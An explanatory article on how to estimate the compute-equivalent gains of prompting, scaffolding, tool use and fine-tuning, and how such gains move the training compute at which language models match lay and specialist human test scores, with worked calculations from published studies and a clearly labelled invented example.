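# Compute-equivalent gains from prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and the training compute at which AI models match people

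## Training compute, test scores and human baselines

A large language model acquires most of the knowledge and skill it shows on tests by learning to predict text from a large body of writing. The more calculation, or compute, goes into this training, the better the model tends to score. Researchers can therefore estimate how much training compute a model needs to match an ordinary person on a given test, and how much more it needs to match a specialist. These estimates depend on how the model takes the test. A model given a few solved examples, a calculator or room to write out its working often scores as well as one trained with several times as much compute. Researchers call that multiple the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

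### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a rule of thumb gives the total from two facts about the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, explained where the six comes from. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then needs a second calculation, which runs backwards through the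 model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two operations forward and four backward make six. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and its training covered 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly the attention operation, which a transformer uses to relate each token to the others around it. Brown and colleagues put attention at less than a tenth of the total compute for most of the models they considered. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a more detailed count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, which is 12 to 20 per cent higher than the rule's estimate. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only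 the active parameters as N. These corrections matter little when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of hundreds or thousands.

### Scores against compute

That spread is the first reason to plot compute on a logarithmic axis. The eight models of the GPT-3 family range from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of about 1,400, and on an ordinary axis all but the largest would fall in the leftmost tenth of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10²² to 10²³ is as long as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude.

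There is also an empirical reason. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes that share a training recipe) and condensed them into a few general measures of capability. Where they could establish the training compute, the main measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family, and the line accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation. Equal improvements within a family therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor. The lines differed between families because some recipes produce more capability from the same compute. A *scaling curve*, which relates models' test scores to their training compute, thus applies only to a particular family and test.

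Scores on a single test cannot follow a straight line for long, since every test has a floor and a ceiling. Guessing earns 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options. At the other end, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can hold even a perfect model below 100 per cent. In between, the score usually traces an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening towards the top. The standard way to write this is the logistic curve. If p is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that a model has covered, then

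log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b log C,

where a and b are constants that the researcher fits to the data.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested how well such a curve predicts the scores of larger models than those used to fit it. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and rescaled multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scored zero. They then fitted a slightly different S-shaped formula, −log Q = A / C^α, in which Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each test. Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two percentage points over twelve tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the error was nearly six points.

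That is a good result, but over a short distance. The distance between lay and specialist performance may be much longer than a factor of seven, and some tests give no early signal at all. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a curve that stays at its floor until an "emergence point" and then rises, so the smallest models' scores are of little use for predicting those of larger models.

### Where people stand on the chart

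Test scores can be plotted against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises with compute. Two lines mark a layperson's score and, above it, a specialist's. These lines are horizontal because a person's score does not depend on training compute. The training compute at which the curve reaches one of these lines is a *crossing point*. The distance between the two crossing points, in orders of magnitude, is the *width of the human range*.

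Suppose a logistic curve of test score against training compute has a floor of 25 per cent and a ceiling of 95, and reaches the layperson's score of 39 at 10²² FLOP and the specialist's score of 81 at 10²⁴. The width is then two orders of magnitude. If a better study of specialists puts their score at 88, the curve reaches that score at nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rise of seven points multiplies the compute required by almost four. In the steep middle of the curve, a rise from 60 to 67 per cent multiplies it by two. An error in a human score therefore shifts the compute estimate most where the curve is flattest, which includes the region near the ceiling where specialists often score.

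Errors of that size are easy to find in the human scores that researchers actually use. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, gathered such scores from the literature. Three of its pairs look like this:

| Test | Less specialised group | More specialised group |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice over many academic and professional subjects) | 34.5% (crowd workers) | 89.8% (experts, as the test's authors estimated) |
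| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 21.9% (skilled people from other fields) | 69.7% or 81.2% (two groups of experts in the field) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40% (one doctoral student in computer science) | 90% (one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad) |

The MMLU expert score is an estimate rather than a measured result. The two figures for GPQA experts differ by more than eleven points. Non-experts on GPQA scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a curve that starts at chance level never crosses their baseline. On MATH, each baseline is one person's score. The left-hand column includes a doctoral student in computer science, so not everyone in it is a layperson.

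*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends human scores as a yardstick partly because they stay fixed, while the best score by a model changes every few months. It also says that small samples make baselines noisy, and calls for evaluators to report at least how many people took the test and what qualifications they had. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab adds that studies differ in the time, incentives and tools they give people. It seems best to treat the two lines as bands and their crossing points as ranges.

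### Why the width matters

Forecasters want these numbers to help estimate how long AI would take to go from lay to specialist performance. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) explained that the time is roughly the distance divided by the speed. He defined the distance by the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, weighted by their economic value, instead of by lay and specialist performance. It runs from AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of these tasks to AI that can perform all of them. He measured it in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the operations needed for a result, each operation counts double.

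Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, with one to eight plausible. At an average of half an order of magnitude a year, closing it would take eight years. A gap of two orders would take only two or three years, because developers could cover much of it by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. His full model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave a median of about three years. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains why the speed matters. Closing the gap quickly leaves less time for people to notice warning signs, for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and for the technology to spread beyond a few groups.

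Historical data on how long AI took to cross the range of human performance are in calendar years, and the times vary widely. Computers took about four decades to go from beating beginners at chess to beating Garry Kasparov, according to Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). In Go, they took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In image recognition, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Language models also seem to have been quick. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they passed average humans on technical and scientific tests in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025, though the Lab had only two to four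 scores for most human groups and warns that such tests leave out much of what experts do at work.

Spans like these depend on both the width of the human range and the pace at which compute and methods improved. Measuring the width in orders of magnitude of compute separates the two. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses, in roughly these units, that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill within a profession. At that rate, climbing from the median of a profession to its top 0.1 per cent, three standard deviations, would take two and a half orders of magnitude. The post describes itself as speculative, and part of its evidence compares the exam results of only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

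### After the main training run

The calculation for GPT-3 covers *pretraining*, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. By convention, "training compute" means the compute used in pretraining unless stated otherwise. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller body of material to bring out particular skills or habits. Its compute is calculated the same way, but it uses far fewer tokens. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates the compute for Toolformer, a model of about six billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning on about 260 million tokens took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth as much.

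Some fine-tuning uses more compute per token. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the total compute includes generating those answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts the compute for generating answers separately from that for updating parameters.

*Inference* is the use of the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a thousand tokens, roughly a billionth of its training compute. Inference on a single question takes so little compute that using much more of it is practical.

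Davidson and colleagues use the name *post-training enhancements* for techniques that improve a model after pretraining, and sort them into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use an external tool, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by adding a solved problem of the same type. Scaffolding enhancements wrap the model in a program that structures its reasoning and passes information between several copies of it. Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce many candidate answers and select one. Data enhancements supply more or better material for fine-tuning. The kinds overlap, since a scaffold often generates several candidates and chooses among them.

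Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same study, reports that these techniques typically improved results on relevant tests as much as 5 to 30 times more pretraining compute would have. The one-time compute needed to apply them was always less than a tenth of the pretraining compute and often less than a thousandth, although some techniques made each answer take up to about a hundred times more compute.

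Even simple changes to a prompt can raise a model's score. On the trivia test TriviaQA, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one solved example and 71.2 per cent with several. All three scores come from the same model, so they share the same position on the compute axis, and a scaling curve can pass through only one of them. Brown and colleagues thought that one example, or sometimes none, made for the fairest comparison with people, but they highlighted the results with several examples.

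A model trained with 10²³ FLOP might reach the specialist's line by using a technique that takes little compute. If the same model would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP of training without the technique, the technique is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Should the crossing point then be put at 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP?

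## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is calculated

The 10²⁴ FLOP in this example is an estimate, because a model trained with that much compute may not exist. Researchers can count the operations used to train a model they have, but they must estimate how much training compute it would have needed to score as well without the technique, often from a handful of published scores.

### The definition

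Davidson and colleagues proposed the measure as a way to compare techniques that different researchers had tried on different tests. Five points on a mathematics test may be a greater advance than five points on a trivia test, and some tests do not use percentages at all. Training compute can serve as a common unit because scores on most tests rise with it. In the four steps of their definition, the *bare model* is the model without the technique under study, and the *enhanced model* is the same model with it:

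1. Train a bare model as efficiently as possible with compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Measure the score, p*, of an enhanced model trained with the same compute C.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a bare model would need to score p*, again with efficient training.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

Training is efficient here if it splits a given amount of compute between model size and number of training tokens in the way that gives the best result. A model trained this way is *compute-optimal*. This condition makes C the smallest amount of compute that reaches the score p, so wasted compute does not affect the ratio. The extra compute in step 3 also has to go into more pretraining on general text, since training on examples of the test's own tasks would itself be an enhancement. Like the scaling curve, the gain applies to one family of models and one test.

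On the chart of scores against compute, a technique moves a model straight up from p to p*. The horizontal distance from this new point to the curve for models without the technique gives the compute-equivalent gain. A distance of one order of magnitude means a tenfold gain.

Davidson and colleagues cite a similar idea from earlier work on game-playing programs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, wanted to relate performance to compute in games whose scores rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a program needs some ability to aim and dodge before it scores 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. The paper therefore replaces the score with *intrinsic performance*, defined as the least compute with which any model in a family reaches that score. The compute-equivalent gain is the enhanced model's intrinsic performance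 divided by the bare model's. In principle, this ratio does not depend on how the test awards points, as long as the scoring ranks the models in the same order. Calculating it requires a family of bare models whose scores reliably rise with compute.

### Three ways to estimate the missing compute

The most direct method would be to train a series of models without the enhancement until one matched the enhanced model. Davidson and colleagues used scores from other researchers' papers instead of running experiments. Depending on what a paper reported, they could obtain a lower bound, a rough point estimate or a value from a fitted curve.

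A lower bound is available when a small enhanced model beats a larger bare one. The bare model would then need more compute than the larger model had, so the gain exceeds the ratio of the two models' training compute. One of their cases is AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs. A version with 284 million parameters, trained on 354 billion tokens, solved 7.5 per cent of a set of problems with the help of several enhancements. A version with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 590 billion tokens, solved 6.7 per cent without them. The factor of six in the rule for training compute cancels, which leaves

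(1.1 × 10⁹ × 590 × 10⁹) / (284 × 10⁶ × 354 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.

The gain is therefore more than 6, but how much more is unknown. Such bounds also depend on which models exist. Google's PaLM family has models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens, so comparisons within it can only produce bounds of about 8, 9 or 67. A technique with a gain of 30 on the smallest model would appear as "more than 8".

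When the enhanced model falls short of the larger bare one by a small amount compared with what scaling usually adds, Davidson and colleagues take the ratio as a rough point estimate. For example, Minerva is PaLM further trained on scientific and mathematical text. On two of its easier tests, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the bare 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which suggests a gain somewhat under 9.

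With bare models of at least three sizes, it is possible to fit a curve and read off the compute at which it reaches p*. The simplest choice is a straight line on the logarithmic axis. If each order of magnitude of compute adds b points, then

C′ / C = 10^((p* − p) / b).

For the two easier Minerva tests this method gives a gain of 5, which agrees with the estimate of somewhat under 9.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses an S-shaped curve instead. Its authors fitted one to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached the score of a model with additional training in reasoning, and divided by the compute of the model they took to be its starting point. For the logistic curve of the previous section, with p and p* as shares of the distance from floor to ceiling, the calculation has a short form:

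C′ / C = [ (p* / (1 − p*)) / (p / (1 − p)) ]^(1/b),

where b is now the steepness of the logistic curve.

The choice of curve matters most for scores near the top of a test's range. The curve in the earlier example has a floor of 25 per cent and a ceiling of 95, and reaches 39 per cent at 10²² FLOP and 81 per cent at 10²⁴. On that curve, a technique that raises a score from 60 to 68 has a gain of 2.2, while one that raises it from 81 to 89 has a gain of 5.1. A straight line through the points at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would give 2.4 in both cases.

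### A worked case: checking mathematics step by step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied how a system can choose well among its own answers. One language model, the generator, writes many solutions to a problem from the MATH test. Another, the verifier, rates them, and the system submits the solution with the highest rating.

The OpenAI researchers compared two ways of training the verifier. In *outcome supervision*, the verifier learns from one label for each solution, usually based on an automatic check of the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning passes this check. In *process supervision*, the verifier learns from a label on each step, up to the first mistake. It then rates a new solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying these probabilities.

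In their large-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned verifiers from GPT-4, and people labelled about 800,000 solution steps. The best process-supervised verifier led to correct answers on 78 per cent of the problems. It could not be compared fairly with the outcome-supervised verifier, because the step labels came mostly from convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome-supervised verifier learned from a much larger, randomly drawn set. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with models that had received roughly 200 times less pretraining compute. All the small verifiers learned from identical sets of solutions, labelled by the large process-supervised verifier instead of people, so only the kind of supervision differed.

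Davidson and colleagues needed three numbers from these results. With outcome supervision, the small system solved 52 per cent of the problems and the large one 72 per cent, so 200 times as much compute bought 20 points. Process supervision added about 8 points to the small system's score. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points cost 8/20 of the distance between the two systems on that axis:

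C′ / C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Two points always lie on a straight line, so the data cannot show whether the assumption is right. The result is also sensitive to small errors. The gain would be 5 if process supervision had added 6 points, and 14 if it had added 10.

The two outcome-supervised systems also differed in their training labels. Davidson and colleagues compared process supervision with the best outcome-supervised alternative. At small scale, that was a verifier trained on the large verifier's judgements of whole solutions, which worked noticeably better than one trained by checking final answers. The large outcome-supervised verifier was trained on final answers. With better labels it might have scored higher, and the extra compute would then have added more points. If it had scored 77 per cent instead of 72, the compute-equivalent gain would fall to about 5. The data seem to support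 a range of roughly 5 to 15 on this one test.

### What the survey found

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen post-training enhancements, generally using data from one paper for each. Most had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and some had a gain above 20.

The gain does not account for the compute or labour a technique requires. The survey separately lists the compute for fine-tuning, usually less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and the extra compute per answer, but it does not estimate human labour. Fine-tuning the step-by-step verifier took about 0.001 per cent of pretraining compute by the survey's estimate, but its 800,000 labels, at five seconds each, would take more than 1,100 hours of work. Techniques with higher gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or for each answer.

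### When the gain changes with model size

Many techniques help large models more than small ones. A single number then no longer describes the technique, and two reasonable definitions of the gain give different answers. Suppose a technique has these effects:

| Training compute | Bare model's score | Enhanced model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 20 | 30 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 40 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 | 90 |

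The enhanced model at 10²³ FLOP scores 60. A bare model needs 10²⁴ FLOP for that, so the gain is 10. Another way to measure the gain is by how much compute the technique saves. The bare model at 10²³ FLOP scores 40, and an enhanced model needs only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to match it, a saving of 4.6 times, if scores rise in straight lines between the rows. Both figures are horizontal distances between the same two curves, one at a score of 60 and the other at 40. They are equal everywhere only when the curves are parallel. Davidson and colleagues use the extra compute needed but regard the compute saved as an equally valid definition.

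Researchers often measure improvements to pretraining by the compute they save. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), for instance, sets a target for a model's error in predicting text and compares how many training steps it takes to reach the target with and without an improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained by the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as one trained by the old method with compute C.

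Gundlach and colleagues show how much such a function can vary. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model that processes text one token at a time, and compared their errors after subtracting the part that no model can remove. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

Extrapolating a gain of this kind to larger models is risky. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that all the improvements they considered together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they changed the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range of their experiments.

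A gain also depends on the method it is measured against. In the same study, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of about two. The step-by-step verifier's gain of 8 is measured against a system that already had a verifier, and it would be larger against a model that answered once.

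### Flat curves and wasted compute

In the straight-line formula, the slope b is in the denominator of an exponent, so a small slope can produce a very large compute-equivalent gain. For a technique that adds 10 points to a score, the gain is about 3 if each order of magnitude of training compute adds 20 points, 10 if it adds 10 points, and 100,000 if it adds only 2. A very large gain may therefore mean only that further pretraining barely improves scores on that test.

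The survey fits a straight line to PaLM's scores on MATH and obtains extreme values. By this method, Minerva's additional training had a gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million when combined with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Even for the smallest PaLM model, trained with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a gain of 1.2 million would imply a training run of more than 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about two thousand times the common estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the line does not describe the real curve. A direct comparison between models had supported a gain of only "more than 67" for the additional training alone. Epoch AI adds that gains of many orders of magnitude refer to training runs that are not currently possible because there is not enough text, and that artificially generated text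 would probably change the curve.

If the bare curve levels off below p*, no amount of compute will bring the bare model up to the enhanced score, and the gain is undefined. If the curve falls, the calculation can make a benefit look like a loss. This happened when Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from chain of thought on AQuA, a test of algebra problems. The bare model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to a smaller model. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the calculated gain was 0.05, which they dismissed as meaningless.

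The same difficulty affects scaffolds that let a model do something it otherwise cannot do, such as run laboratory equipment. Without the scaffold, a model scores zero whatever its size. For this reason, the survey doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain for many scaffolds and suggests comparing one scaffold with another instead.

Inefficient training distorts the gain less visibly. PaLM's largest model was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla study of compute-optimal training recommended about 20. Much of the compute used to train that PaLM model therefore improved it little. When a smaller enhanced model matches it, the ratio of their training compute overstates the gain.

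A formula from the Chinchilla study, which Gundlach and colleagues use for a similar purpose, allows a rough correction. It predicts a model's error L in predicting text from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

The least compute that can reach a given error is then

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

By the formula, efficient training could have reached the same prediction error as PaLM's largest model with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but the actual run took 2.5 × 10²⁴. The model with 62 billion parameters was trained more efficiently, using 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP where 2.2 × 10²³ would have been enough. The two models' actual training compute differs by a factor of about 9, but the compute they needed differs by a factor of only about 3. A technique that lifts the smaller model just past the larger one would therefore have a gain of "more than 9" by the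 survey's method and "more than 3" after the correction. The correction is approximate, since the formula comes from other models and test scores need not follow prediction error exactly, but it shows that the survey's lower bounds are reliable only when the larger model was well trained. The survey's method would instead understate the gain if the smaller model had seen far more tokens than was efficient and the larger model had seen the right number.

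### Which models and which tests

Comparing models from different families adds further uncertainty. In two of the survey's cases, the enhanced model and the bare model differed in design and training data as well as size. In one, Davidson and colleagues compared Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from larger models, with ChatGPT, whose training compute is not public. They estimated that ChatGPT took 4 to 24 times as much compute and used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10, as the gain. Epoch AI had a related problem with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which may have started from GPT-4o or a later model.

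Researchers who introduce a technique also choose which tests to report, and they may prefer tests on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues point out a less obvious bias, which arises because they can calculate a gain only if a paper compares the technique with a larger model that doesn't use it. Researchers are more likely to include that comparison when it favours their technique. Favourable comparisons will often come from tests on which larger models do poorly, and those tests inflate the gain most.

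When a test allowed several comparisons between small enhanced models and large bare ones, Davidson and colleagues' survey generally used the one with the highest gain. This is sensible if the scores are exact and the gain is the same at every model size, because each comparison then gives a lower bound on the gain, and the highest bound is closest to the truth. But if scores are noisy or the gain varies with size, the rule selects the most favourable comparison.

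A technique's gain on one test, even if measured accurately, may be a poor guide to its gain on others. Toolformer, the model with a calculator and a search engine, had a gain above 20 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic but showed no significant improvement in translation, although it had a translation tool. More pretraining, by contrast, tends to improve a model on a wide range of tasks. A technique with a gain of 20 on one test therefore does not make a model generally equivalent to one trained with 20 times as much compute.

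### Whether the errors cancel

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and have little confidence in any single estimate. They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate, and that experiments can identify the most misleading ones. They argue that the estimates together show that cheap techniques can produce improvements that would otherwise require 10 to 100 times as much pretraining compute.

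Averaging reduces independent errors. Suppose each of fourteen estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, some too high and some too low. Their average on a logarithmic scale will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.3. But if all fourteen are too high by a factor of three, the average is also too high by a factor of three, and adding more estimates of the same kind will not correct it. The true gain would then be about 7 for a reported gain of 20, and less than 2 for a reported gain of 5.

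Several of the survey's errors raise its estimates. It chose favourable tests, compared selectively with larger models, used undertrained PaLM models and kept the highest value. Other choices lower the estimates. Many of the figures are lower bounds, and where a paper offered several baselines without the enhancement, Davidson and colleagues used the strongest. The net effect is hard to know from the survey alone, but their second estimate for chain of thought is some evidence. With a family of models that they expected to be better trained, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, whereas the first estimate had been above 9 on several. The new tests involved less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most, so PaLM's inefficient training explains only part of the drop.

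A widely used estimate from pretraining research, based on published results, was that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill (2025) argued that correcting for one systematic bias, a correlation between models' size and their measured efficiency, might lower that figure about tenfold.

The survey is therefore good evidence that cheap techniques can improve results as much as a severalfold increase in training compute on tests that suit them. It is weaker evidence that a typical gain is 5 or 20, and weaker still for tests chosen without the technique in mind. Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, which would remove most of the shared errors. These would compare models from the same family with and without the technique, use compute-optimal training, and rely on tests specified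 in advance.

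## How a gain moves the crossing points

An experiment of this kind would plot two curves on one chart, one for the bare models and one for the enhanced models. Each curve crosses a given human score at a different point, and the compute-equivalent gain is the distance between the two crossing points.

### The size of the shift

Suppose that bare models reach a human score h at training compute C_bare, and enhanced models reach it at C_enh. If the gain is G, an enhanced model with compute C_enh scores as well as a bare model with compute G × C_enh. Both score h, and bare models score h at C_bare, so G × C_enh = C_bare. On the logarithmic axis this becomes

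log₁₀ C_enh = log₁₀ C_bare − log₁₀ G.

A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of G lowers the crossing point by log₁₀ G orders of magnitude. A gain of 2 lowers it by 0.3, a gain of 10 by one and a gain of 50 by 1.7. If a technique lets a model match the specialist's score with 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 10²⁴, both figures are correct crossing points, the lower one with the technique and the higher one without it.

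The derivation assumes that the bare curve reaches h and is still rising there, so that only one amount of compute corresponds to that score. It also assumes that the two curves describe the same family of models on the same test, and that the human score does not change when the model's conditions do. G has to be the horizontal gap between the curves at h. At a fixed score, the extra compute needed and the compute saved are the same number. A gain measured at a different score can be used only if the gap is the same at both scores.

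Published gains are rarely measured at the scores people get. The step-by-step verifier had a gain of about 8 on MATH, measured at a score of about 60 per cent. The human baselines for that test are 40 and 90 per cent, so the gain was not measured directly at either crossing point.

The choice of height can greatly change the estimated gain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 per cent, and only 0.67 months at 88 per cent. Over a year, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3, and the last by a factor of about 250,000. The paper presents these numbers as a warning against relying on a single threshold, and the 88 per cent figure is not believable as a rate of progress.

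For the width of the human range, only the ratio of the two gains counts:

enhanced width = bare width − log₁₀ (G_specialist / G_lay).

Overestimating both gains by a factor of three puts both crossing points about half an order of magnitude too low but leaves the width of the range between them correct. Unequal errors make the width wrong too. Gains are easiest to overestimate where the bare curve is flat, as it is near the ceiling, where specialists often score. A careless estimate will therefore tend to make a technique seem to narrow the range more than it does.

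### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A layperson scores 35 per cent on a test and a specialist scores 65 per cent. Bare models reach these scores at 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Between those two levels, their scores rise steadily by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Models compared | Gain at the lay line | Gain at the specialist line | Lay crossing point (FLOP) | Specialist crossing point (FLOP) | Width |
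|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare models only | none | none | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Enhanced models, constant gain | 10 | 10 | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 2 |
| Enhanced models, growing gain | 2 | 50 | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| Bare models at the lay line, enhanced models at the specialist line | none | 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 (apparent) |

### Constant gains

If the gain is 10 at both lines, the enhanced curve runs parallel to the bare one, one order of magnitude to the left. A forecaster who ignored the technique would place both crossing points at ten times too much compute but would still get the width right.

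A simple formula shows what this requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and related a model's capability A to its training compute C:

A = k ln C + b.

Let k be how much capability rises with extra compute, and b the quality of the methods. The range of compute between two levels of capability depends only on k. A technique that raises b by Δb has the same gain, exp(Δb / k), at every level, so it doesn't change the width of that range. A technique that raises k makes the curve steeper and narrows the range. In their main estimates, Ho and colleagues assume that progress raises only b. They had too few leading models at different scales to test this assumption.

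Direct evidence exists for some changes to pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer and trained both versions at various sizes. The reducible part of the prediction error fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern version and −0.089 for the older one. If test scores depended only on this error, a range of training compute spanning two orders of magnitude for the older version would span 1.9 for the modern one, so the gain is close to constant. However, the largest of these models had only 29 million parameters, and techniques applied after pretraining may behave differently.

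A technique that adds the same number of points to every model does not always have a constant gain. The gain is constant in the invented example because the bare curve is straight, so 15 extra points always equal one order of magnitude of compute. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with human scores of 39 and 81 per cent, a technique that adds 8 points to every model has a gain of 5.1 at the lay line and 2.7 at the specialist line. The width therefore rises from 2 to about 2.3 orders of magnitude.

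### Gains that grow with scale

In the third row of the table, the technique helps little at the lay line but a great deal at the specialist line. The enhanced models' scores rise by about 50 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, compared with 15 for bare models. They therefore need only a fourfold increase in compute to get from the lay line to the specialist line, while bare models need a hundredfold increase. A forecaster who knew only the 50-fold gain at the specialist line and applied it at both lines would put the lay crossing point at 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 25 times too low, and would miss that the technique brings the two crossing points closer together.

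If both lines continue straight below the layperson's score, they meet at about 28 per cent and 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and below that point the technique makes models worse. Something like this happened with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with ordinary prompts. The improvement was also larger on more complicated problems. If those problems separate specialists from laypeople, that is another reason to expect a larger gain at the specialist line.

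The best-measured growing gain is the advantage of transformers over LSTMs in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two at two prediction errors, and the advantage rose from 7.9 at the higher error to 29 at the lower one. Their fitted curves imply that LSTMs needed about 2.0 orders of magnitude more compute to get from the higher error to the lower one, and transformers about 1.4. The difference matches the formula for the width, since log₁₀(29 / 7.9) ≈ 0.6.

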